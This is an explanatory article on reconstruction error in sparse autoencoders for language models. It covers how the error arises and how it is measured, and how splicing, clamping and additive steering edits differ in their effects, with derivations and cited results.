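# Reconstruction error in sparse autoencoders and its consequences for interventions

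## What is reconstruction error in a sparse autoencoder?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that approximates a language model's internal state as a sum of a few learned parts. Interpretability researchers, who study how a model arrives at its outputs, train SAEs because the internal state is a long list of numbers with no obvious meaning, while the learned parts often match something a person can name, such as a topic or a language. The approximation is never exact, and the reconstruction error is the difference between the model's real internal state and the SAE's approximation. Anyone who edits a model through an SAE must decide how to handle this error.

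### From activation to reconstruction

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. It computes these probabilities through a stack of layers, and Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B has 36. At each layer and token position, the model holds a vector of numbers called the activation, written here as $x$, which has 4,096 entries in Qwen3-8B. Most of the sparse autoencoders (SAEs) discussed here work on the residual stream, the running sum of the earlier layers' outputs. Within a layer, an attention sublayer moves information between token positions, an MLP sublayer transforms it at each position, and both add their outputs to the sum. Later layers read only from that sum.

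The individual entries of $x$ are poor units of analysis. The usual explanation is superposition, meaning that the network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space can't have more mutually perpendicular directions than dimensions, so some feature directions overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that a reading along one direction then picks up interference from the others. Superposition is still workable if only a few features are present at once. An SAE assumes this picture and looks for a very large set of directions, only a few of which are needed for any given token.

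It has two halves. The encoder turns the activation into a much longer vector,

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}),$$

whose entries are the latents. The value of a latent on a token is its activation strength, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of them to exactly zero. The decoder then builds the reconstruction:

$$\hat{x} = W f(x) + b = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i .$$

Each column $d_i$ of $W$ is a decoder vector, the direction that latent $i$ adds to the reconstruction. All the columns together form the dictionary, and the bias $b$ is a constant vector that the SAE adds on every token. The error is what remains:

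$$e = x - \hat{x}.$$

The reconstruction error $e$ is a vector of the same length as the activation $x$. Its value differs on every token, and $x = \hat{x} + e$ holds exactly. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes SAEs for Qwen3-8B that have about 65,000 latents and use 50 or 100 of those latents to reconstruct the 4,096 numbers in each activation.

Training minimises a loss with two terms, while the language model itself stays fixed:

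$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)).$$

The squared error penalises inaccurate reconstruction, $S$ penalises the use of latents, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of $S$. In early SAEs, $S$ was the sum of the activation strengths (the L1 penalty). *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a suite of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, instead penalised the number of active latents. Its $\sigma$ was JumpReLU, which leaves values above a learned threshold unchanged and sets those below it to zero. TopK SAEs need no penalty because they keep only the $k$ largest latents.

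This loss doesn't include the language model's predictions, so it trains an SAE to approximate the activation but not to preserve the model's behavior. There are exceptions. For *Gemma Scope 2*, the successor suite for Gemma 3, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) finetuned a few SAEs with an added loss term for the change in the model's output.

### Why the error is not zero

Part of the error is a deliberate result of the sparsity penalty. Suppose the SAE has reconstructed most of an activation, leaving a remainder $r$, and an inactive latent has a decoder vector $d$ of length one. Activating that latent can lower the squared error by at most $(r \cdot d)^2$. If the penalty adds $\lambda$ to the loss for each active latent, even an ideal encoder leaves this one off whenever $(r \cdot d)^2 < \lambda$. Anything faintly present in the activation therefore ends up in the error, even if the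 dictionary has a direction for it.

The dictionary's finite size also contributes to reconstruction error. Lieberum and colleagues found that wider SAEs, which have more latents, reconstruct better at the same sparsity, and they note that wider SAEs capture some features that narrower ones miss completely. However, the evidence suggests that increasing width alone won't eliminate the error. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) starts from an earlier OpenAI finding that squared error falls with width along a power law towards a constant above zero.

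The OpenAI team's guess was that activations contain something denser than a sparse sum of directions, for instance Gaussian noise. Noise of that kind spreads over all dimensions about equally, so no small set of directions can capture much of it. Other structure fits badly for geometric reasons. Engels had earlier found features in language models that lie on a circle, and a single latent, which can only scale one fixed direction, cannot trace a circle. (Engels and colleagues go on to split the error into a linear part, which a linear map of the activation predicts, and a nonlinear rest.)

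The encoder also adds some error. Picking the best few vectors from a dictionary of many thousands is a hard search problem, and the encoder uses only one matrix multiplication and a threshold. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, kept trained dictionaries and replaced the encoder with an iterative search. The search recovered more of the model's performance with the same number of active latents, so an SAE's dictionary can represent some of what the SAE misses.

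Then there is shrinkage, the systematic underestimation of activation strengths by SAEs with the L1 penalty. The simplest case shows the mechanism. Let the activation be $a\,d$, a positive multiple of a single decoder vector of length one. The SAE picks the strength $f$ that minimises

$$(a - f)^2 + \lambda f,$$

and the minimum is at $f = a - \lambda/2$ (for $a > \lambda/2$). The right answer was $a$. The latent undershoots because the penalty charges for every unit of strength, and the missing piece points along a direction that the dictionary already contains.

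Rajamanoharan and colleagues measure the effect with the relative reconstruction bias,

$$\gamma = \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}[\hat{x} \cdot x]},$$

which is 1 for an unbiased SAE and below 1 under shrinkage; in the one-vector case it equals $1 - \lambda/2a$. Their L1-trained SAEs came out below 1, and further below as $\lambda$ rose. Their own design, the gated SAE, decides which latents are active separately from how strong they are, applies the penalty only to the decision, and scored close to 1. A penalty on the number of latents removes the incentive too, since a strong latent then costs no more than a weak one.

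Shrinkage explains only part of the error, though. When the same team corrected just the activation strengths of an L1-trained SAE, they closed a small part of the gap to the gated design. Most of the gated design's improvement came from better encoder and decoder directions. Reconstructions can also be shorter than the activations without shrinkage. An unbiased SAE satisfies $\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat{x}\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert^2 - \mathbb{E}\lVert e\rVert^2$, so its reconstructions are shorter on average whenever there is any error.

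### How to measure it

L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. Every measure of error needs to be reported with L0, because an SAE can nearly always achieve a smaller error by activating more latents.

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the mean squared error relative to the spread of the activations around their mean $\bar{x}$:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}.$$

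The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is 0 for a perfect SAE and 1 for one that always returns the mean. Because FVU is a ratio of squared lengths, it makes the error look shorter than it is. At an FVU of 0.19, the error vector is about 44% of the typical length of $x - \bar{x}$. Definitions vary. *Llama Scope* (2024), which covers Llama-3.1-8B, divides by the squared length of $x$ itself. If the activations sit far from the origin, this larger denominator makes the same error look smaller.

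Both L0 and FVU stop at the activation. To see the effect on the output, one splices the reconstruction into the model, that is, puts $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$ and lets the later layers run on it. The increase in cross-entropy, the model's average loss in predicting the actual next token, is the delta loss. Loss recovered puts this increase on a scale:

$$1 - \frac{\text{CE}(\hat{x}) - \text{CE}(x)}{\text{CE}(0) - \text{CE}(x)},$$

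where $\text{CE}(0)$ is the loss after replacing the activation by zeros.

The same loss recovered score, even one near 1, can mean very different increases in loss depending on where the SAE is inserted. Rajamanoharan and colleagues report that Gemma-7B has a loss of 2.54, which rises to 19.59 when they zero the residual stream at layer 20. The denominator of the score is therefore about 17, and an SAE with 99% loss recovered still adds 0.17 to the loss. Zeroing the output of the MLP in the same layer raises the loss by only 0.15, so a score of 99% there would mean an increase of 0.0015. Partly for this reason, they suggest reporting the raw increase in loss.

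Cross-entropy has a blind spot of its own, since it looks only at the probability of the token that actually came next. KL divergence compares the whole distribution $p$ of the original model with the distribution $q$ of the spliced one:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\Vert\, q) = \sum_t p(t) \log \frac{p(t)}{q(t)}.$$

KL divergence is zero only if the original and spliced models assign the same probability to every token $t$. It therefore registers any change in the model's predictions, including changes that lower cross-entropy loss and would look like improvements by that measure. Lieberum and colleagues saw the loss fall in this way when they spliced SAEs from the base version of Gemma 2 9B into the chat version and measured the loss on user prompts. They attribute this to the chat model's training, which does not reward predicting what users write.

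### Why a small error can have a large effect

Squared distance weights errors in all directions equally, although the later layers are more sensitive to some directions than others. For example, an activation might have 99% of its variance along a direction that the later layers ignore and the remaining 1% along a direction that decides between "yes" and "no". An SAE that captures only the ignored direction would have an FVU of 0.01 but lose the information that decides the answer. For a small error $e$, splicing in the reconstruction changes the loss by about $-g \cdot e$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation, so the effect depends on the direction of $e$ as much as on its length. *ReSAE* (2026) similarly argues that explained variance measures recovery in coordinates that have no special role in the model's own computation.

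In Gemma Scope, SAEs on the residual stream and on single sublayers have roughly comparable FVU, but splicing in the residual-stream SAEs consistently raises the loss more. Lieberum and colleagues conjecture that this is because a sublayer's output is a small fraction of the residual stream, so a large relative error in that output causes only a small relative error in the input to later layers, while an error in the residual stream affects that input directly.

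A large difference in fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) can also come with only a small difference in loss. On responses from the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, SAEs trained on the base model have clearly worse FVU than SAEs trained on the chat model, but almost as good a loss. The team guesses that the base SAEs miss chat-specific features that have little effect on the next token.

*ScopeSAE* (2026) reports an error that is almost perpendicular to the gradient (a cosine of about 0.01), yet the model predicts better on the reconstruction than on the original activation. Adding the perpendicular part of the error back raised cross-entropy by 0.33. The small-error formula predicts that this part has no effect, so the error was evidently too large for the formula to apply. The improvement is unusual, since replacing activations with SAE reconstructions normally increases the loss, and it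 is not safe to expect it from SAEs in general.

### How large the error is in current SAEs

Public suites of SAEs now cover several model families. Gemma Scope 2 covers Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Its SAEs have 16,000 to a million latents and target L0s from 10 to 150. For steering and similar work, Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends the SAEs with 262,000 latents and an L0 of 30 to 60.

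Two papers give reconstruction error figures for released residual-stream SAEs. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports FVU on Wikipedia text. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) report a percentage they call reconstruction error, which may not be exactly FVU.

| Suite | Model and layer | Width | L0 | Error | Source |
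|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B, layer 6 | 16k | 38 | FVU 0.226 | *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B, layer 6 | 16k | 76 | FVU 0.186 | *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 4B and 12B, four layers each | 16k | within 10–150 | about 14% | Fraile Navarro and colleagues |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3-8B, layer 31 | 64k | 100 | about 34% | Fraile Navarro and colleagues |

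Doubling the number of active latents in the Gemma 2 SAE removed only about a sixth of the squared error. The Qwen figure is presumably favourable, since Fraile Navarro and colleagues tried four layers and chose layer 31 based on its reconstruction error.

All of these numbers depend on how the SAE is tested. For Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues found that the error is close to zero on the first few tokens of a text and rises after that, so the two FVU figures, which were measured on 128-token passages, are probably slightly lower than they would be on longer ones.

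Scores based on the model's output look far better. For SAEs with 65,536 latents at layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports 0.991 to 0.993 on a cross-entropy score and 0.984 to 0.985 on a KL score, where 1 means the output is unchanged. The error may still matter for an intervention, because these scores are averages over ordinary text on a normalised scale, and an intervention usually targets one particular behaviour.

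### The choice that every edit involves

Researchers intervene on models in three main ways. Steering adds a vector, often a multiple of one decoder vector, to the activation while the model runs. Clamping sets a latent to a chosen value, whatever value the encoder gave it. Ablation replaces a component, such as a latent, with zero or its average value.

Clamping or ablating a latent produces an edited reconstruction, and the later layers take a complete activation as input. One option is to pass on the edited reconstruction alone, which drops $e$. With the Gemma 2 SAE at an L0 of 76, dropping $e$ displaces the activation by about 43% of its typical distance from the mean, even before any edit. The other option is to add $e$ back, so that the edit is the only change. Steering that adds a vector directly to the activation also keeps $e$, without computing it. Keeping $e$ avoids the displacement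 but also passes on whatever $e$ contains, unedited.

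## How do splicing in a reconstruction and adding a decoder vector differ?

Splicing in a reconstruction and adding a decoder vector can make the same change to the latents but pass different activations to the later layers. A short derivation shows how these activations differ and when clamping a latent is equivalent to adding its decoder vector.

### Three formulas

Write $\Delta$ for the change to the latents. It has one entry per latent, and the entry is zero for every latent that the edit leaves alone. The edited latents are $f(x) + \Delta$, and because the decoder is a matrix plus a constant, it turns them into

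$$W(f(x) + \Delta) + b = \hat{x} + W\Delta.$$

The reconstruction moves by $W\Delta$, a weighted sum of decoder vectors. Since $\hat{x} = x - e$, splicing the edited reconstruction into the model gives

$$x_{\text{splice}} = x - e + W\Delta.$$

The error-preserving edit adds the original error back:

$$x_{\text{keep}} = x + W\Delta.$$

These two results differ by $e$ for every $\Delta$. When $\Delta = 0$, the error-preserving edit returns the original activation $x$, but the splice still replaces $x$ with $\hat{x}$. *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (2026) uses the spliced form on a network that controls robots. It multiplies each selected latent by a scale and adds an offset, and it notes that a scale of 1 and an offset of 0 give the plain SAE reconstruction.

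Clamping latent $i$ to a value $\alpha$ means choosing $\Delta$ with the single nonzero entry $\alpha - f_i(x)$. With the error kept, this becomes

$$x_{\text{keep}} = x + (\alpha - f_i(x))\, d_i.$$

Additive steering with a fixed strength $s$ gives

$$x_{\text{steer}} = x + s\, d_i.$$

Both formulas move the activation along $d_i$ and differ only in the coefficient. A clamp recomputes the coefficient on each token from the latent's current value. Additive steering uses the same coefficient $s$ on every token, which is equivalent to raising latent $i$ by $s$ and leaving the reconstruction error unchanged.

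An edit can therefore also preserve the error without computing it. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), which edits image representations, decodes the latents before and after the change and adds the difference to the original activation. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) does the same in models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. Its edit multiplies a latent by a factor $c$, which shifts the activation by $(c - 1) f_i(x)\, d_i$, so a latent that is zero stays zero however large $c$ is.

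### A worked example

Suppose a model's activations have three coordinates, and an SAE has two latents and no bias. The decoder vectors are $d_1 = (1,0,0)$ and $d_2 = (0,1,0)$, so the third coordinate of every reconstruction is zero. The encoder sets the first latent to three quarters of the activation's first coordinate (a mild case of shrinkage) and the second latent equal to the second coordinate.

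On the activation $x = (4,3,1)$, the latents are 3 and 3, so the reconstruction is $(3,3,0)$ and the error is $e = (1,0,1)$. The dictionary could have represented the error's first coordinate, but the encoder did not capture it. The third coordinate is outside what this dictionary can represent.

Clamping the first latent to 10 changes the latents by $\Delta = (7,0)$, which moves the activation by $(7,0,0)$. Splicing gives $(10,3,0)$, while the error-preserving edit and additive steering with $s = 7$ both give $(11,3,1)$.

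Suppose a later layer computes five times the third coordinate, and the model uses the result for something unrelated to the first latent. The error-preserving edit leaves this value at 5, but splicing reduces it to 0. An experimenter might attribute the resulting change in behavior to the first latent, although any other spliced edit would also have caused it.

The clamp and the fixed addition give the same result here only because the latent started at 3. The table also includes a token where the first latent is off and one where it is already above the target.

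| First latent before the edit | Activation | Clamp to 10, spliced | Clamp to 10, error kept | Add $7\,d_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | (4, 3, 1) | (10, 3, 0) | (11, 3, 1) | (11, 3, 1) |
| 0 | (0, 3, 1) | (10, 3, 0) | (10, 3, 1) | (7, 3, 1) |
| 12 | (16, 3, 1) | (10, 3, 0) | (14, 3, 1) | (23, 3, 1) |

Where the latent is off, the clamp pushes by 10 and the addition by 7. Where the latent is at 12, the clamp pulls the activation back by 2, while the addition pushes it a further 7 in the original direction. If the aim is to make sure that a concept is present, pulling back is an odd thing to do. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering methods, tries a variant called minimum clamping that acts only when the latent is below the target, so that the coefficient is $\max(\alpha - f_i(x),\, 0)$. (It made no significant difference to the benchmark's steering scores.)

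During text generation, a clamp should also add less once the edit gets the model to write about the latent's topic, whereas a fixed addition keeps adding the full amount. This is because the new text will tend to activate the latent by itself, leaving the clamp a smaller gap to fill.

The spliced column has the same entry in every row because the decoder vectors in the example are perpendicular, so the first coordinate always ends up at exactly 10. In a real dictionary, many decoder vectors overlap, so other active latents also contribute along $d_1$ and the splice no longer fixes the total.

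### What a spliced edit measures

The following is a derivation, not an experimental finding. Let $m$ be some number measured at the model's output, such as the log-probability of a particular answer, treated as a function of the activation at the edited layer. The earlier small-error formula for the loss carries over to $m$, with $g$ now the gradient of $m$ at the original activation $x$. The error-preserving edit displaces the activation by $W\Delta$, so

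$$m(x_{\text{keep}}) - m(x) \approx g \cdot W\Delta.$$

This is the effect that the experimenter wants to know. The spliced edit displaces the activation by $W\Delta - e$, so

$$m(x_{\text{splice}}) - m(x) \approx g \cdot W\Delta - g \cdot e.$$

The second term doesn't contain $\Delta$, so it would be present even if the experimenter had edited a different latent or none. Depending on its sign, it can make the latent appear to have an effect it doesn't have, or hide an effect it does have. The problem is worst for small edits, because $g \cdot W\Delta$ shrinks with the edit while $g \cdot e$ stays the same size.

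Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested the version of the first-order formula that keeps the error on four pairs of models and SAEs, drawn from GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They ablated single latents and compared the change in the answer's log-probability with the gradient's prediction. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the right sign in 91–97% of cases. They also point out that the effect of a finite edit depends on how the gradient changes along the way, so the formula should be less accurate for a very strong clamp. It can also fail for the error, which is often a large displacement, as it did in the ScopeSAE result.

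The same first-order reasoning shows why a clamp and a fixed addition of equal average strength can have different average effects. Averaged over tokens, the effect of the clamp is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\alpha - f_i)\, d_i \cdot g\big] = (\alpha - \mathbb{E} f_i)\,\mathbb{E}[d_i \cdot g] - \text{Cov}(f_i,\, d_i \cdot g).$$

Adding a constant $s = \alpha - \mathbb{E} f_i$ reproduces only the first term. The covariance matters if, for example, the output is more sensitive to the direction $d_i$ on tokens where the latent is weak. The clamp then makes its largest shifts where they affect the output most, so its average effect is larger than that of the addition. Guo and colleagues derive a general form of this covariance term, the edit-gradient covariance, and show that it is zero for any edit that is the same on every prompt.

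### The unedited splice as a control

A researcher who splices can remove most of the unwanted term by also running the model with the unedited reconstruction $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$. Comparing the spliced edit with this run, instead of with the original model, cancels $-g \cdot e$. In the worked example, five times the third coordinate is 0 in both spliced runs, so the comparison correctly shows that the clamp has no effect on it. Comparing with the original model would show a drop of 5.

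This cancellation would be exact if everything after the edited layer were linear. Later layers aren't linear, and a second-order expansion shows what remains. Let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of $m$ at $x$, which describes how the gradient changes as the activation moves. The error-preserving edit has the effect

$$m(x_{\text{keep}}) - m(x) \approx g \cdot W\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}(W\Delta)^{\top} H\, W\Delta.$$

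For the spliced edit, expand around $x$ with the displacement $W\Delta - e$, then subtract the same expansion for the unedited splice, whose displacement is $-e$. The terms $-g \cdot e$ and $\tfrac{1}{2} e^{\top} H e$ cancel, leaving

$$m(x_{\text{splice}}) - m(\hat{x}) \approx g \cdot W\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}(W\Delta)^{\top} H\, W\Delta - e^{\top} H\, W\Delta.$$

The last term is an interaction between the error and the edit, and the control can't remove it. To this order, the gradient at the reconstruction is $g - He$, so the controlled comparison gives the effect of the edit on a model that is already running without the reconstruction error. That model may respond to the latent differently than the original model does.

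The interaction can be as large as the effect of the edit. In the earlier example with activation $(4,3,1)$, suppose that a later layer multiplies the first coordinate by the third. The original value is $4 \times 1 = 4$. The unedited splice gives $3 \times 0 = 0$ and the spliced clamp gives $10 \times 0 = 0$, so clamping the latent appears to do nothing compared with the control. With the error kept, the same clamp gives $11 \times 1 = 11$, an increase of 7. The interaction $e^{\top} H\, W\Delta$ is also 7, so the whole effect disappears when the splice drops the error.

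Transformers contain many multiplications of this kind. Attention multiplies queries by keys, and the MLP sublayers of Gemma and Qwen multiply one projection of their input by another. The normalization before each sublayer also creates an interaction, because it divides the activation by a measure of its size. Reconstructions tend to have smaller norms than the activations they replace, so after a splice the same $W\Delta$ can make up a larger share of what the next sublayer receives.

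Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, provide some evidence on how strongly the parts of an activation interact in practice. On each prompt, they removed the contributions of the 16 most active latents in random combinations, held the error fixed, and measured how well a sum of individual effects could predict the result. The sum would be exact if the later computation were linear up to a constant. It wasn't exact in any of their 57 combinations of model, layer and behavior, though the shortfall was often small. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the sum left about 2% of the variance unexplained on the median prompt.

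This is mildly reassuring about the unedited-splice control, but it concerns interactions among latents. The edit's interaction with the error could be larger, because the error is often a much longer vector than one latent's contribution. Measuring that interaction takes four runs: the original model, the error-preserving edit, the unedited splice and the spliced edit. Subtracting the edit's effect without the splice from its effect with the splice gives the interaction exactly, at any strength. However, the first two runs already give the edit's effect on the real model, so anyone who has them doesn't need the control to estimate it.

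### The recipe of *Scaling Monosemanticity*

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues already used the error-preserving clamp in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). They trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on the middle-layer residual stream of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model at the time. To steer the model, they split the activation at every token position of every input into the reconstruction and the error, set one latent to a chosen value, decoded, and added the unchanged error to the result. The later layers then ran on this sum.

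Their SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations, with fewer than 300 latents active on an average token. The error therefore contained up to 35% of the variance. At 35%, splicing in the reconstruction would have moved the activation by about 59% of its typical distance from the mean, even with no latents changed.

Templeton and colleagues expressed the clamped value as a multiple of the latent's maximum on the SAE's training data, and typically used multiples between −10 and 10. (Negative values are possible, although their encoder never outputs one, because the decoder multiplies $d_i$ by whatever number it receives.) Interesting results usually required values outside the range the latent reaches on its own. The team suspects this is because a latent is normally active together with several related ones, and they were changing only one. At around 100 times the maximum,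 the model typically broke down, for instance by repeating a single token indefinitely.

At these strengths, a clamp is almost the same edit as a fixed addition. If a latent's maximum is $M$ and the clamp is at $10M$, the shift $\alpha - f_i$ lies between $9M$ and $10M$ on any token within the latent's usual range, which is close to adding $10M\,d_i$ everywhere. The latent's current value matters when the clamp is inside or near that range.

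The recipe is still in use. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write it out in three equations and apply it to Gemma 2 with the Gemma Scope SAEs, on all tokens including the marker that begins the sequence. Other papers keep the error but choose $\Delta$ differently. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, take a group of latents from a donor sentence, for example one with a plural subject, and copy their values into a recipient sentence with a singular one. The edit adds

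$$\sum_{i \in G} \big(f_i(x_{\text{donor}}) - f_i(x)\big)\, d_i$$

to the recipient's activation, where $G$ is the group. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses this formula with an extra factor for strength. *ESSI* (2026), which removes concepts from the output of an image generator, subtracts only the change that the selected latents contribute and gives the reason directly: to keep the reconstruction error out of the edit.

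Plain additive steering is also common, as in *No Matter Who You Are* (2026), a study of sycophancy in language models. Splicing is still used, however. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) edits the latents of a speech recognition model and replaces the activation with the decoded result. An earlier example, *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024), clamps latents during a run in which the SAE's output has already replaced the activation.

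The formula for the final activation shows which kind of edit a paper performs. If it contains only the decoder's output, and neither the original activation nor the error, the edit drops the error. This can't be inferred from the paper's terminology. The Whisper paper calls one of its methods additive because it adds to the latents, but the method drops the error. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes splicing SAEs into the model, but it adds the error back, so the model is unchanged when no edit is made.

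### Strengths and units

Coefficients don't carry over from one model to another. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) adds decoder vectors rescaled to length one and sets the coefficient based on the typical length of the activations at the steered layer. On its prompts, the average length was about 1,577 in a Qwen model, 772 in a Gemma model and 35 in a Llama model, and the coefficients ran up to 1,000, 400 and 10, respectively. A coefficient of 10 is therefore a substantial push in the Llama model but negligible in the Qwen model. The relative strength of the same addition also varies within the Qwen model, because activations averaged only about 840 on the tokens it generated.

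Many SAEs also work on rescaled activations. If the SAE receives $x/c$ for some constant $c$, its decoder vectors are in the rescaled units, so the edit to the original activation is $c\,W\Delta$. Leaving out the $c$ gives an edit of the wrong strength. If the SAE's input is normalized by subtracting the mean of its coordinates, the direction needs a correction as well. In that case, *D-Scope* (2026), which steers image generators, subtracts from each decoder vector the mean of that vector's entries.

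### Why the encoder may not return the latents that were set

An edit can go exactly as planned and still fail a natural check, which is to run the encoder on the edited activation and see whether the latent now has its chosen value. In the worked example, the error-preserving clamp to 10 produced $(11,3,1)$. The encoder takes three quarters of the first coordinate, so it returns 8.25 on this activation and 7.5 on the spliced activation $(10,3,0)$.

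As a result, applying the same clamp twice isn't the same as applying it once. The second time, the encoder returns 8.25, so the clamp adds another 1.75 and moves the first coordinate to 12.75. With repeated clamping, the coordinate approaches 13.33, where the encoder returns 10.

For a general SAE, let $w_j$ be the row of the encoder matrix that belongs to latent $j$. An error-preserving clamp on latent $i$ changes the number that enters the encoder's nonlinearity for latent $j$ by

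$$(\alpha - f_i(x))\; w_j \cdot d_i.$$

To recover the values that were set, we would want $w_i \cdot d_i = 1$ and $w_j \cdot d_i = 0$ for every other latent $j$. No encoder can satisfy these conditions for the whole dictionary when there are more latents than dimensions. With 65,000 latents and 4,096 dimensions, the matrix of all these products has rank at most 4,096, so it cannot equal the identity matrix, which has rank 65,000.

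The encoder's thresholds keep small overlaps from activating other latents, but the spillover grows in proportion to the edit. If $w_j \cdot d_i = 0.3$ and latent $j$ is 2 units below its threshold, adding $7d_i$ raises its pre-activation by 2.1 and activates it. In a TopK encoder, a newly strong latent can also push the weakest active one out of the top $k$, even if the two are unrelated.

Even a perfect encoder might not recover the latent value set by the edit. The edit keeps the old error vector, but running the SAE again can divide the new activation differently between latents and error. For $(11,3,1)$, the best-fitting value for the first latent is 11, not 10, because the preserved error contributes one unit along $d_1$.

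Actual encoders also produce worse sparse codes than a separate search for the best code on each activation would, and researchers call this shortfall the amortization gap. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that an encoder made of one linear map and a nonlinearity must have this gap even when the true sparse code is recoverable in principle. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) states more generally that the gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough, and trained well enough, to return the optimal code for every activation.

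Experiments on synthetic data, where the right answer is known, also suggest that the problem lies in the dictionary. In *Beyond SAEs* (2026), encoders didn't fully recover the latents' strengths even when training had learned a good dictionary, but recomputing the strengths helped little when the dictionary was poor. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) kept SAE dictionaries fixed and replaced the encoder with an iterative search, but this still performed worse than a method that learned its own dictionary.

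This affects the edit as well as the later check, because clamping or copying a latent uses the encoder's value to set the size of the shift. Zhang and colleagues tested this for copied latents by keeping the dictionary fixed and refitting the strengths of the latents that the encoder had activated. They accepted only refits that reconstructed the activations at least as well. The original and refitted strengths were both reasonable descriptions of the same activations, but they gave different edits.

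On 304 inputs to Llama-3.1-8B, the edit with the encoder's values made the model prefer the donor's answer 175 times. The edit with refitted values, rescaled to the same total length, failed on 11 of those inputs and succeeded on one other. When the team instead rescaled it to match the first edit's KL divergence from the unedited model, the two edits produced the same decision on every input. So on these inputs, the choice of values mattered mainly because it changed the edit's strength, and it affected the decision only in borderline cases. Additive steering avoids the issue because it doesn't use the encoder.

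The encoder's response to altered activations matters most when someone edits several layers in one run. *ReSAE* explains that if each SAE writes its reconstruction into the model, the earlier replacements change the activations that a later SAE receives, and these can drift away from those it was trained on. *ReSAE* therefore subtracts the part of the later activation that a linear map predicts from the earlier reconstruction, and trains and runs the later SAE on the remainder. Error-preserving edits reduce the problem because a layer with $\Delta = 0$ passes its activation on unchanged, but a strong edit at one layer still changes the input to every later SAE.

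## How much does a model change when a reconstruction replaces its activation?

Replacing an activation with its unedited reconstruction only subtracts the reconstruction error $e$, so any change in the model's output is caused by removing that error.

### The rise in loss

Replacing activations with reconstructions from early SAEs noticeably worsened a model's predictions. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that doing this at layer 2 alone of Pythia-70M, a very small model, raised perplexity from 25 to 40. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, so the loss rose by $\ln(40/25) \approx 0.47$.

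An increase of 0.1 in the loss raises perplexity by about 11%, and an increase of 0.2 raises it by about 22%, but these figures are hard to judge without a point of comparison. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) proposes finding how much pretraining compute a model would need to reach the same loss. With a 16-million-latent SAE spliced in, GPT-4 had the loss of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute, even though the SAE scored 98.2% on loss recovered.

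A high share of explained variance is no guarantee of a cheap splice either. In many models, a few entries of the activation are enormous on certain tokens, and these massive activations put most of the variance along one direction. SAEs reconstruct that direction almost exactly. If it holds a share $w_1$ of the variance, the fraction left unexplained in all the other directions is therefore about

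$$\frac{\text{FVU}}{1 - w_1}.$$

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* describes SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B that explain 99.96% of the total variance but miss 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Removing that direction before the SAE runs and adding it back afterwards reduced the damage from splicing in the reconstruction by up to 44% at the same sparsity.

### Gurnee's comparison with random vectors

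Any large enough change to an activation will do some damage, so Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, tested whether the SAE's error does more damage than its size would suggest. Gurnee used residual-stream SAEs for GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model whose activations have 768 dimensions. On about 2 million tokens, in sequences of 128, Gurnee replaced the activation at every position of one layer with its reconstruction and measured the KL divergence from the original predictions. The main baseline instead replaced each activation with a random vector at exactly the same distance from the original as the reconstruction.

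| What replaced the activation | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Random vector at the same distance | the baseline |
| Random vector with the same cosine similarity | about the same as the baseline |
| Reconstruction | 2.2 to 4.5 times the baseline, depending on the layer |
| Reconstruction, rescaled to the original length | slightly above the plain reconstruction |
| Original activation, rescaled to the reconstruction's length | almost zero |

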